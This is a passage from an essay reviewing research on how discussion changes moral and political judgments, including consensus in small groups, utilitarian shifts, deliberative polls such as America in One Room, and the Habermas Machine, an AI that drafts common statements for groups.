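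The results were as expected, but they are weak evidence. The researchers sorted the answers by type, such as a sum of money, a monthly allowance or the cost of medical treatment, and checked whether people moved towards or away from the most common type. This method missed changes within a type, so someone who went from 1,000 to 100,000 euros would have counted as not moving. The researchers also had to exclude about a quarter of the answers. On reviewers' advice, they moved the results to a supplement, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from them.

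Discussion can also change many people's judgments even when a study finds "no consistent effect". If half of the participants become stricter after a discussion and half become more lenient, the average can stay the same even though everyone has changed their mind. Researchers have to follow individual groups to see these changes.

### Three people and two minutes

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of audiences at public events. The first analysed 3,288 people at a TEDx day in Buenos Aires, and the second analysed 582 at the TED conference in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience heard four stories, rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable the behaviour in each was, and also rated how sure they were. The stories were a version of Haidt's siblings, parents who smother a crying baby to save the rest of the family from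 soldiers, an abortion in the twentieth week, and researchers who delete an apparently self-aware AI that has asked them not to.

They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per story to agree on a shared rating. If they couldn't agree, they wrote an X. Afterward, participants in Buenos Aires, but not in Vancouver, privately rated the stories again.

Groups whose members started far apart agreed less often. But among groups with the same gap between their highest and lowest ratings, those with somebody in the middle were more likely to agree. A group with ratings of 0, 5 and 10 was more likely to agree than one with 0, 9 and 10, although two people in the second group already nearly agreed. Groups were also more likely to reach consensus when the person in the middle was confident and the person with the lowest rating was not. People with middling views are usually less sure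 of them, but nearly a third of those who answered 5 put their confidence at 8 or more, a group Navajas and colleagues call "confident grays". The person in the middle influenced the group's rating more than either of the others did, especially when confident.

A confident gray seems to do the job of an outside mediator from within the group. The first opinion of the person at one extreme helped predict the later private rating of the person at the other extreme, but only in groups that reached consensus.

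Some of this change would have happened without discussion, because people who answer the same question twice tend to drift away from extreme ratings. To check, the researchers had 98 students rate the stories twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. Only 12.8 per cent of their extreme ratings changed, compared with 45.5 per cent after discussion. The difference is large, but the students were younger than most of the TEDx audience, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two conditions at random. Drift may also explain part of the advantage of groups with someone in the middle.

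After discussion, the group's average private rating was further from the middle of the scale in 41.1 per cent of cases, closer in 42.5 per cent, and unchanged in the rest. Groups that became more moderate moved 1.49 points on average, compared with 1.11 for groups that became more extreme. The groups' starting positions explain some of this pattern. For example, a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, but its middle member is at 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it follows that member.

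Sunstein's warning about polarization therefore applies to many small groups, but far from all, depending on who is in them. The study can't show which groups improved, because moving towards 5 is an improvement only if the truth lies near 5. A confident moderate can lead people to a bad compromise as easily as to a good one. Participants nevertheless became more confident in their views, and even those whose groups had failed to agree gained a little confidence.

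### Are groups more utilitarian?

Other researchers have asked whether groups lean towards a particular kind of moral judgment. In this research, a judgment is utilitarian if it favours the greatest overall benefit, and deontological if it follows a moral rule, such as not lying or not killing, even when the overall result is worse. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, found that groups' judgments were more utilitarian than those their members had made alone.

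Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the same experiments in detail. In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups read stories in which someone breaks a moral rule for the benefit of many. In one story, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. Publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs, so the journalist ignores the evidence. Participants first rated each choice alone, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). They then rated half of the stories as a group, after up to three minutes of discussion, and finally rated alone again.

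The groups found the rule-breaking more acceptable than individuals did, but their members had agreed to verdicts they didn't hold in private. When people answered alone again, their ratings were the same as at the start, whether or not they had discussed the story.

Keshmirian favours the idea that the groups were more utilitarian because company reduces the stress of approving something that breaks a rule. In a second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, measured stress was lower after the group discussion than before. She also considers whether people wanted to look virtuous, but that should have made the groups less utilitarian, because other people tend to trust those who stick to rules. The change didn't last, as it should have if the arguments had persuaded them.

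The second experiment supports this explanation less well than it first appears to. Stress was even lower by the end of the last private round, when the group's calming effect should have been wearing off. If that effect carried over, as Keshmirian suggests, the utilitarian judgments should have carried over too. Participants may instead have got used to the stories. The average ratings were 3.87 alone, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 alone afterwards. The last two don't differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't establish whether people dropped the group's view in private.

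A person who approves of sacrificing one person to save five may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or be readier than others to act. *Many heads* couldn't distinguish these possibilities. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a mathematical model to separate them and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were. Groups cared as much as individuals about moral rules and were no readier to act. This counts against the stress explanation, which implies that breaking a rule bothers people less when they are in a group.

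Groups' greater attention to consequences doesn't necessarily mean that they think harder, because thinking harder doesn't always have that effect. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which people who reflected on the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules. A shift towards or away from utilitarianism also can't be used to measure improvement, because philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for more than two centuries.

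More recent work puts the utilitarian shift itself in doubt. In two preregistered studies in Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues*, people judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and alone again. For each dilemma, they rated how acceptable the utilitarian and deontological options were and, separately, how far morality required each. The groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required, and didn't become more utilitarian.

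Germar describes this as agreeing on the least common denominator. Suppose Helen thinks Paul must come for August, and Paul thinks he must keep earning so that he can keep paying. They can end the quarrel by agreeing that either would be fine and neither is a duty, which leaves no one obliged to get up at night for their mother. The agreement is real and might be right, but they reached it by dropping the claims they were arguing about.

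The groups in these studies also moved towards the view that most of their members already held, and this time the change lasted into people's later private judgments. The evidence on lasting change is therefore mixed. Navajas and colleagues found it in groups that reached consensus, and Germar found it too, but Keshmirian's first experiment did not. All of these researchers asked participants again within the same session, so their results don't show what people thought a month later.

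### Dilemmas in the classroom

In the late 1960s Moshe Blatt, a doctoral student of Kohlberg's, had school classes discuss moral dilemmas week after week, while the teacher drew out disagreements and supported arguments slightly more advanced than most of the pupils' own. Blatt and Kohlberg reported in 1975 that pupils moved up by part of a stage on average and were still ahead of other pupils a year later. These lessons had a clearer effect than the laboratory discussions, perhaps because they lasted months rather than minutes.

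In 1983, Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs recorded pairs of college students in such discussions and counted how often one of them worked on the other's reasoning, for example by extending it, finding a flaw in it or combining it with their own. They called this transactive discussion. If Paul says that money is his share, Helen can repeat that she is exhausted, or she can ask whether he would accept money from her in place of visits if he were the one who was ill. Only the second reply addresses Paul's reason. Pairs who did this more often were more likely to advance.

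This is some of the best evidence that arguing, and not just extra time or information, improves moral reasoning. But it's still a correlation, so students who were about to advance anyway may have been better at engaging with what their partners said.

In 1985, André Schläfli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education that used the Defining Issues Test, which presents a dilemma and asks people to rate how important various considerations are. Programmes built on discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), compared with about 0.1 for ordinary academic courses. Programmes shorter than three weeks had little effect. Adults gained more than schoolchildren.

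The effect is modest, and part of it may come from practice, since the test uses dilemmas much like those discussed in the programmes. The test also asks people to recognise good considerations, which is easier than coming up with them during an argument with a sibling. Keshmirian cites one result closer to the siblings' situation. Nichols and Day found in 1982 that groups reasoned at a more advanced level than individuals. As with the classroom studies, this counts as better reasoning only if one accepts the scale used to measure it.

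### The abolition of the slave trade

Hindsight is a firmer standard for moral judgment than Kohlberg's stages, since hardly anyone now defends slavery. Mercier and Sperber use this standard to contrast a man who reasoned badly about slavery with a country that reached a better view through argument.

Mercier and Sperber present Thomas Jefferson as an example of how people reason when nobody checks their arguments. Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, yet he kept nearly two hundred people enslaved at his plantation. He was a brilliant reasoner who used his ability to find objections to emancipation. He predicted a race war and listed supposed defects of Black people, claiming both that they needed little sleep and that they were disposed to sleep.

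But Jefferson did hear from people who disagreed. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black mathematician and astronomer, wrote to him and quoted the Declaration of Independence back to him. Jefferson replied politely but continued to hold slaves. His case shows that a clever person can resist good arguments when accepting them would cost him a fortune, which is a different problem from having nobody to argue with.

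Britain dominated the transatlantic slave trade by the end of the eighteenth century. Defenders of the trade said that Africans were better off on the ships than at home, and that abolition would ruin whole cities and make tea undrinkable without sugar. Abolitionists answered that the trade contradicted what their listeners already believed about Christianity and English liberty. Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence, former slavers testified about what they had seen, and freed slaves published their life stories.

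In Parliament, William Wilberforce argued from his opponents' own premises. Edward Long, a historian whom the slavers liked to quote, had written that the slaves with the lightest work had the most children. Wilberforce concluded that if owners were less brutal, the enslaved population would sustain itself and nobody would need the slave trade. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually. The House of Lords asked for more time, war with France caused further delay, and both houses voted for abolition in 1807.

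Here people exchanged reasons in public for two decades and reached a view that almost everyone now thinks was right. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that economics and international politics also helped. The evidence for group argument is also limited because this is a single case, which they chose knowing how it ended. Americans also argued about slavery for decades, but it took a civil war to end it. Much of what changed British minds was Clarkson's information, which might have worked without any debate. And the people the abolitionists won over were mostly not slave owners, so the abolitionists were more like litigants persuading a judge than like Helen persuading Paul. Owners gave way only in the 1830s, when Parliament freed the slaves in most of the empire and paid the owners £20 million.

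The abolitionist movement also began among people who agreed with each other. One of Mercier and Sperber's favourite examples is a group of twelve abolitionists, Quakers among them. They say such a group needn't polarize, because its members can still disagree and exchange reasons about practical matters, such as how to run a campaign. That is plausible, but the group's members had nobody to argue with about whether slavery was wrong until they sought out opponents.

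The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws a different lesson from the same history in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). She thinks power biases moral reasoning, so people who benefit from an injustice keep finding justifications for it. Argument alone seldom corrects this, in her view. Abolition also needed what she calls contention, in which people pressed their claims through petitions, boycotts and slave revolts until the powerful had to take them seriously. Enslaved people had no seats in Parliament, so its members could debate slavery for years without including the people who had most reason to object.

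## What changes minds in deliberative polls?

Deliberative polls often change people's political opinions, but researchers disagree about which part of the event causes the change. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, receives information, discusses the issues for hours or days, and answers the survey again. Random selection partly addresses Anderson's worry about who gets to take part, because it brings in people who would never stand for election. The questions are about policy, such as how many refugees a country should admit, so they mix facts with moral judgments.

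### From recruitment to the last questionnaire

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised deliberative polls, has run them in many countries. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and record its opinions before presenting any arguments. A committee whose members disagree checks a briefing booklet that sets out the case for and against each proposal. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, usually over a long weekend. Each group has a moderator trained to hide their own views, and agrees on questions for panels of opposing experts. Before going home, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in private.

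Deliberative polls have no vote and no joint statement, so participants have less reason to go along with their group than in other events of this type, which end in a joint decision. In a citizens' jury, up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger (British Columbia's had about 160 members) and meets over several weekends before making a recommendation.

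By the final questionnaire, participants have read the booklet, listened to experts, argued with strangers and eaten several meals with them. They also knew in advance that they would have to discuss the booklet, which may have made them read it more carefully. Members of the control group usually only answer the survey twice. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of all this, but not whether the reading, the experts or the arguing caused it.

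### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known recent deliberative poll, held in Dallas in September 2019. There, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefing or the discussions.

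The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans chose one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Democrats chose the other, and most people in each party who took a side leaned the same way as those at their party's extreme. After the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together on 22 of the 26. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one on a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap shrank only slightly but Republicans moved to the Democrats' side.

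Some of the changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The parties didn't always move towards each other, however. Both became more opposed to cutting refugee admissions, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further.

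People who had started at 0 or 10 on the scale also moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, because a person at 10 can only stay there or come down. Navajas and colleagues had also seen extreme ratings soften among students who only answered twice. But the changes in Dallas remained significant on all 26 proposals when the researchers compared them with changes in the control group, so repeated questioning can't fully explain them. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals.

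Participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Fishkin and his colleagues explain this with an old idea from social psychology, that hostile groups come to like each other more if they meet as equals and work on a shared task. In Dallas, that task was agreeing on questions for the experts.

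Anderson's worry still applies to one part of the weekend. The organisers invited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants were there to discuss whether they should have to leave. Many participants spoke about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, which may have partly made up for that absence.

### A year later

Most of the changes in opinion faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and the remaining effect relative to the control group was close to zero.

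Fishkin and his colleagues argue that changes of opinion don't have to last if the purpose is to advise a government, which needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. It does matter whether they last if the aim is to make people better at reasoning about politics, although people could keep better reasoning habits even if their new opinions fade.

There is some evidence that participants kept a habit. Ten months later, they were more likely than controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge about Congress had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they apparently picked it up afterwards. They also followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than controls. Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening".

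The participants also planned to vote differently. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among people who had been in Dallas. That difference is surprisingly large for a weekend held a year earlier, and the researchers can explain only a little of it. They estimate that the weekend's changes in policy views raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points. If nearly everyone chose one of the two candidates, the difference between the leads would require a rise of about 12 points.

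These follow-ups come closer than the moral studies to measuring how well people reason later without help, but they mostly measure interest and confidence. A person can follow a campaign closely and still be unable to answer an objection from the other side.

### Information or talk?

Fishkin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the briefing causes most of the opinion change in deliberative polls. They cite earlier polls that tested parts of the process separately, in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also say that information on its own can backfire, making partisans hold their views more firmly. This second reason is weaker, because Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had already tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and found no backfire.

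Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), however, found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that members of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more while taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. They conclude that private reflection, which they call "deliberation within", may matter far more than advocates of public discussion assume.

This result is hard to interpret because the jurors read the information before discussing the issue, so opinions that were easy to change could have changed before the discussion began. If the discussion had come first, it might have appeared more influential. The jurors also knew they would have to defend their views to eleven strangers, so they may have read with likely objections in mind, which they might not have done if they had expected no discussion. The study also covered only one jury.

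A better way to separate the effects of information and discussion is to give some people the information without the discussion. *Does talking matter?* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2020) did this with a citizens' assembly in Ireland. One comparison group received the same information as the assembly's members but did not deliberate. Its opinions did not change in the same way as the members' opinions, so the researchers conclude that deliberation has a separate effect.

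The most direct evidence that discussion adds something comes from comparing people who spent a weekend at an assembly with people who read a booklet at home. This was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers didn't fully control who ended up in which group. People who agree to attend an assembly may be readier to change their minds than people who agree to read a booklet. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of everything else that happens when people gather, including coffee breaks and the feeling that somebody important is listening.

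The findings of Goodin and Niemeyer and of O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter can both be right, since information may produce most of the change while discussion adds to it. The two may also work together, if people learn more from a briefing when they expect to argue about it.

### Arguments aimed at somebody

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) examines what in a discussion might change people's minds, using transcripts of an online deliberative poll from January 2004, ahead of that year's American presidential primaries. The analysis covers 264 people in 15 groups, who discussed subjects such as Iraq and free trade over voice chat in five one-hour sessions. They could hear but not see each other, which hid some signs of social status.

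Participants justified their points more often, and better, when they were replying to a particular person than when they were addressing the whole group. Coders classified the 2,332 statements about the issues by whom the speaker was addressing and how well the speaker justified the point. Speakers gave some justification in nearly 90 per cent of their replies to one person, compared with less than 69 per cent of their statements to the group. They gave good justifications in about 75 per cent of replies and about 41 per cent of statements to the group.

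Westwood then counted how many justified statements each participant had received from people more liberal than themselves on an issue, and from people more conservative. On all four issues he could test, each extra statement from a more liberal person was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative people were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues.

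Westwood tested participants' knowledge before and after with 31 questions, and those who learned more were not clearly more likely to change their opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that information is what changes minds. But most of the questions were about the candidates' positions, so a participant could learn a lot about how tariffs affect prices without scoring any higher.

These results fit the argumentative theory, in which speakers are lazy until someone challenges them. But Westwood could only observe who talked to whom. People who were already wavering may have said so, and attracted more replies from the side they were about to join. His analysis also doesn't show that the reasons themselves changed minds, since being singled out by name might have been enough. He counted only justified statements, so he didn't compare their effect with that of unjustified ones,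 and he had too few examples of the best and worst justifications to tell whether better reasons changed more minds.

Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, tried to explain the changes in another poll and could not. In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change through interpreters. Two months later they were still somewhat more favourable to immigration than before, at 5.79 on a ten-point scale compared with 5.47, while the 729 people in the control group had barely moved. Sanders tested five explanations:

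- The people who agreed to come might have been unusually open to changing their minds.
- They might have learned more about politics.
- Some groups might have had better discussions than others.
- People might have moved towards their group's average opinion.
- Participants might have found certain sources useful, such as the experts, the politicians, the booklet or chats with other participants.

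He dealt with the first by weighting the data so that participants resembled the control group in education, gender and interest in politics. This hardly changed the results. For the other four, he tested 72 possible effects and found four that were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. One of the four was the opposite of what was expected, because people who had started above their group's average moved further above it.

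Arguments may still have played a part. Sanders had no usable coding of the discussions, so he relied on participants' ratings of how good the discussions were and what had helped clarify their thinking. People may not know what changed their minds. He also looked for factors that pushed everyone in the same direction, such as towards more liberal views on immigration, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Westwood could detect such changes because he knew which side each speaker was on.

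### Pressure from the group and from the organisers

Sanders also suggests that participants may pick up the outlook of the organisers, who are generally liberal-minded academics, even though the organisers try hard to be neutral. In Brussels, participants became more favourable to the European Union itself, which wasn't one of the topics. Sanders proposes running otherwise identical events with organisers who present themselves differently.

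America in One Room gives this idea mixed support. Participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects, as Sanders would expect, but they moved to the right on the economy, one of the largest changes. Democrats' support for a 15-dollar minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please liberal professors.

Pressure from other participants is a more familiar worry. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for it in 21 deliberative polls. They examined 2,601 group-issue pairs, counting each small group once for every issue it discussed. They tested whether members' opinions converged, whether groups moved towards the nearer extreme, as Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts, and whether groups moved towards the opinions of socially advantaged members, such as men or the better educated.

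None of these distortions was strong or regular. Members became very slightly more alike, and groups tended, if anything, to become a little more moderate and to move slightly away from the views of the advantaged. Two of the researchers had helped to develop deliberative polling, so they had an interest in this result, but it rests on a large number of cases. The result applies to groups with balanced briefings, trained moderators and secret final questionnaires, and most arguments, including the one at Helen's kitchen table, have none of these.

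Small changes to the rules of a discussion can alter its effects. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Baechtiger and Deville-Naggay, 2014) reports an experiment in Geneva in which groups discussed whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some groups asked their members to take a position at the outset, some did not, and some had them reflect first.

Opinions changed most in the groups whose members did not have to take a position. These people were also the most influenced by their group, but they learned nothing measurable and their discussions were poor. People who had to take a position at the outset changed their opinions least and were least influenced by their group, yet they learned significantly more and had better discussions.

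A plausible explanation is that people who have committed themselves have something to defend, so they look for reasons and give the others something definite to attack, while uncommitted people can drift towards whatever the group seems to think. Attitude change is a poor measure of good argument, because in this experiment the set of rules that changed the most opinions also produced the worst discussions.

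### Who changes places with whom

Averages can hide large changes in individual opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring opinion mixing, which is whether people change places relative to one another. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and their discussion might turn out in two ways.

| | Before | After: everyone moves towards the middle | After: some people change places |
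|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Sam | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tara | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Omar | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Both discussions end with the ratings 4, 5, 6 and 7, so a pollster who saw only the totals couldn't tell them apart. When everyone moves towards the middle, Ruth is still the most sceptical and Omar the most enthusiastic, but in the other discussion Ruth has overtaken Sam and Tara has overtaken Omar.

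Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), measures this difference. Four people make six pairs. The researcher counts the pairs that keep their order, subtracts the number that reverse it, and divides by the total. If everyone moves towards the middle, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 6/6, or 1. If Ruth overtakes Sam and Tara overtakes Omar, four pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Lower values mean more mixing, and a complete reversal would give −1.

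Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll asked 6,342 people in 32 countries about bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and the 2023 poll asked 1,529 people in four countries about generative AI. Each had a control group that answered the surveys without the briefing or the discussions. The rank correlation was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and on 41 of 44 in the second.

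The difference is very consistent in direction but small. In the 2022 poll, the typical rank correlation was 0.296 for the control group and 0.248 for participants, so about 65 of every 100 pairs kept their order in the control group, compared with 62 among participants. In 2023 the figures were 69 and 66. Most of the reordering also happened in the control group, which had no discussion, because many people gave a different answer the second time they were asked.

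Agreement didn't always increase either. In the 2022 poll, participants' opinions became more spread out on 39 per cent of the questions, compared with 3 per cent in the control group. Goyal and colleagues point out that deliberation doesn't consistently produce either consensus or polarization. They also cite a review of eighty papers on the subject, in which about as many reported rising polarization as falling.

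They read the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views rather than just conforming. But conformity could also produce it. Suppose Ruth, who starts at 2, joins a group that mostly likes the proposal, while Omar, who starts at 9, joins one that mostly dislikes it. If both simply go along with their groups, they swap places. The correlation covers everyone in the poll, so it would be the same if a good argument had persuaded each of them. The briefing could also have caused some of the mixing, since only participants received it.

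### Examples, new ideas and an automated moderator

Goyal and colleagues analyzed the discussions in a third poll, *Shaping Our Future*, held in 2021. The 617 participants, from 38 American colleges and universities, discussed subjects such as how to elect the president and whether to tax wealth. A language model rated 6,232 of their statements for how far each supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it and how new its content was.

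Groups that spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further in its favour. Opinion rose 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale in a group whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive than in one whose statements averaged neutral. The link was stronger in groups that gave more justification, but not in groups that introduced more new ideas.

The measures don't quite show that giving reasons matters more than supplying information, though the result suggests it. The model scored a statement's justification by whether it "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a careful argument from principle might score lower than a story about a cousin's medical bills. The estimate for new ideas is also too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one almost as large as the effect for justification.

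The finding is also observational. Nobody assigned some groups to give more examples than others, and this poll had no control group. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of their new opinions. To test this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at people who had said nothing about a proposal, on average 28 per cent of a group. They too moved towards what they had heard, though less strongly, and justification again strengthened the link. This makes it less likely that people were only voicing changes they had already made, but the silent members had read the same briefing, which could have changed their minds too.

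All three polls took place on a Stanford platform where software moderates the discussion. Groups of about 5 to 12 people see a queue of speakers, and each speaker gets up to 45 seconds. The group votes on when to move to another proposal, then drafts, edits and ranks its questions for the experts. According to Goyal and colleagues, an earlier study found that participants were as satisfied with discussions on the platform as with those in person, and that speaking turns were as evenly shared.

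The platform moderated more than 2,000 small groups in the 2022 poll. Software has already replaced the human moderator in these events, but participants still argue with each other. An AI that wrote each group's common position would take over more of the process.

### Keeping the briefing and dropping the discussion

Suppose a city wants its residents' considered opinion on a new road but can't afford a weekend event. It sends everyone a balanced briefing and a chatbot that answers questions about it, then asks for their opinions without bringing them together.

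Many of them would probably still change their minds. Much of the change among Goodin and Niemeyer's jurors came before the formal discussion began. But the Irish experiment suggests the city would lose some of the effect, and Fishkin's earlier polls suggest it could lose most of it. The size of the loss probably depends on the subject. People may have no opinion on an obscure subject like road drainage until they read the booklet, but most have heard the facts about immigration many times from their own side.

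The chatbot could restore part of what the city removed. If people can change their minds by listening, as the silent participants seem to have done, recorded or written arguments might also work. If people need a reply to the particular point they have made, a chatbot can give one at any hour. None of these studies included an AI that argued back, so they can't show whether people would respond to one as they do to a neighbour.

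Contact with other participants would be harder to replace. The briefing could describe undocumented immigrants, but participants in Dallas heard about them from people with undocumented relatives. Republicans and Democrats also grew warmer towards each other, probably partly because they had met, and residents who only talk to a chatbot don't meet anyone. The city might not notice either loss if it measured only how much opinions on the road had changed.

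These polls strengthen one claim behind the worry about AI, that talking does more than supply facts. They give less support to the claim that talking improves people's judgments, because most of them measure how far opinions moved, and in Geneva opinions moved most after the worst discussions. If Helen, Paul and Nora each received a fair summary of what night care costs and how often their mother wakes, they might well agree on a rota sooner. But Paul would learn that someone gets up at three in the morning without having to answer the sister who does it.

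## What happens when an AI writes a group's common position?

People usually endorse a joint statement that an AI has drafted from their private opinions, and some move closer to each other's views after reading it. Most of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Unlike the members of a deliberative poll, these participants never talked to each other, so the experiments show how much agreement a group can reach without arguing.

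### Opinions, drafts and ballots

Each group of about five people started with a question about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write a private paragraph on it. The paragraphs averaged 65 words, and most gave a reason as well as a position.

A language model then uses the paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the 16. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements, which the participants then rank in a real election.

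Next, everyone privately criticises the winning draft. The AI uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again. Finally, they say whether they prefer the winning revision or the winning first draft. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The second model learned to predict rankings from those of earlier participants. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people strongly endorsed. The system's success therefore depends largely on predicting what each person will accept.

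### A small election

Suppose Helen, Paul and Nora give the system their views on their mother's care, and it writes three statements:

- **A:** "Each of us must take some of the nights."
- **B:** "Each of us owes a share, in time or in money."
- **C:** "Each of us should decide freely what to give."

It predicts that the siblings would rank them like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
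| Helen | A | B | C |
| Paul | B | C | A |
| Nora | C | B | A |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that starts by comparing the candidates two at a time. Paul and Nora prefer B to A, and Helen and Paul prefer B to C. B therefore beats each of the others two votes to one and wins. It is the first choice of only one sibling, but nobody ranks it last.

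Sometimes no statement beats all the others. If Nora resented Paul's money and ranked B last, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two votes to one, leaving the three statements tied.

In larger groups the majorities usually differ in size, and the Schulze method uses the difference. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The method links victories into chains and rates each chain by its smallest majority. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 4, so A also finishes ahead of B and wins.

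The rule also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. When a language model writes 16 statements at once, several may differ by only a few words.

Every ballot counts equally. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, want the system to consider how much each person has to lose. Helen and Nora have one vote each, even though Helen gets up at three in the morning and Nora visits at Christmas. People's reasons aren't counted either, so Helen's point about the nights can affect the result only if it gets into a draft or changes how somebody ranks the drafts.

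### Better than which mediators?

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The researchers taught these mediators, who were not professionals, how to write a good group statement and paid them a bonus each time the group preferred theirs. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, without a round of criticism.

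Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative. The panel saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

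The AI's win over amateurs is modest, and an experienced mediator might have beaten it. A current model might well do better, since the researchers collected their data in 2023 with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The participants still wouldn't talk to each other with either an experienced mediator or a newer model.

In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after their criticism to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. After everyone had written criticisms, the AI produced some drafts with access to them and some without. Groups preferred the drafts that used the criticisms. The participants' objections therefore improved the text, even though nobody in the group heard anyone else's.

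### Did anyone change their mind?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. If four people out of five agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 points. In the main experiments, this gap grew by about 8 points on average. One person in a group of five moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person changing sides in one group out of five. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set of groups, and by similar amounts in the other two.

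Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30 per cent of rounds and not changing their view in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought.

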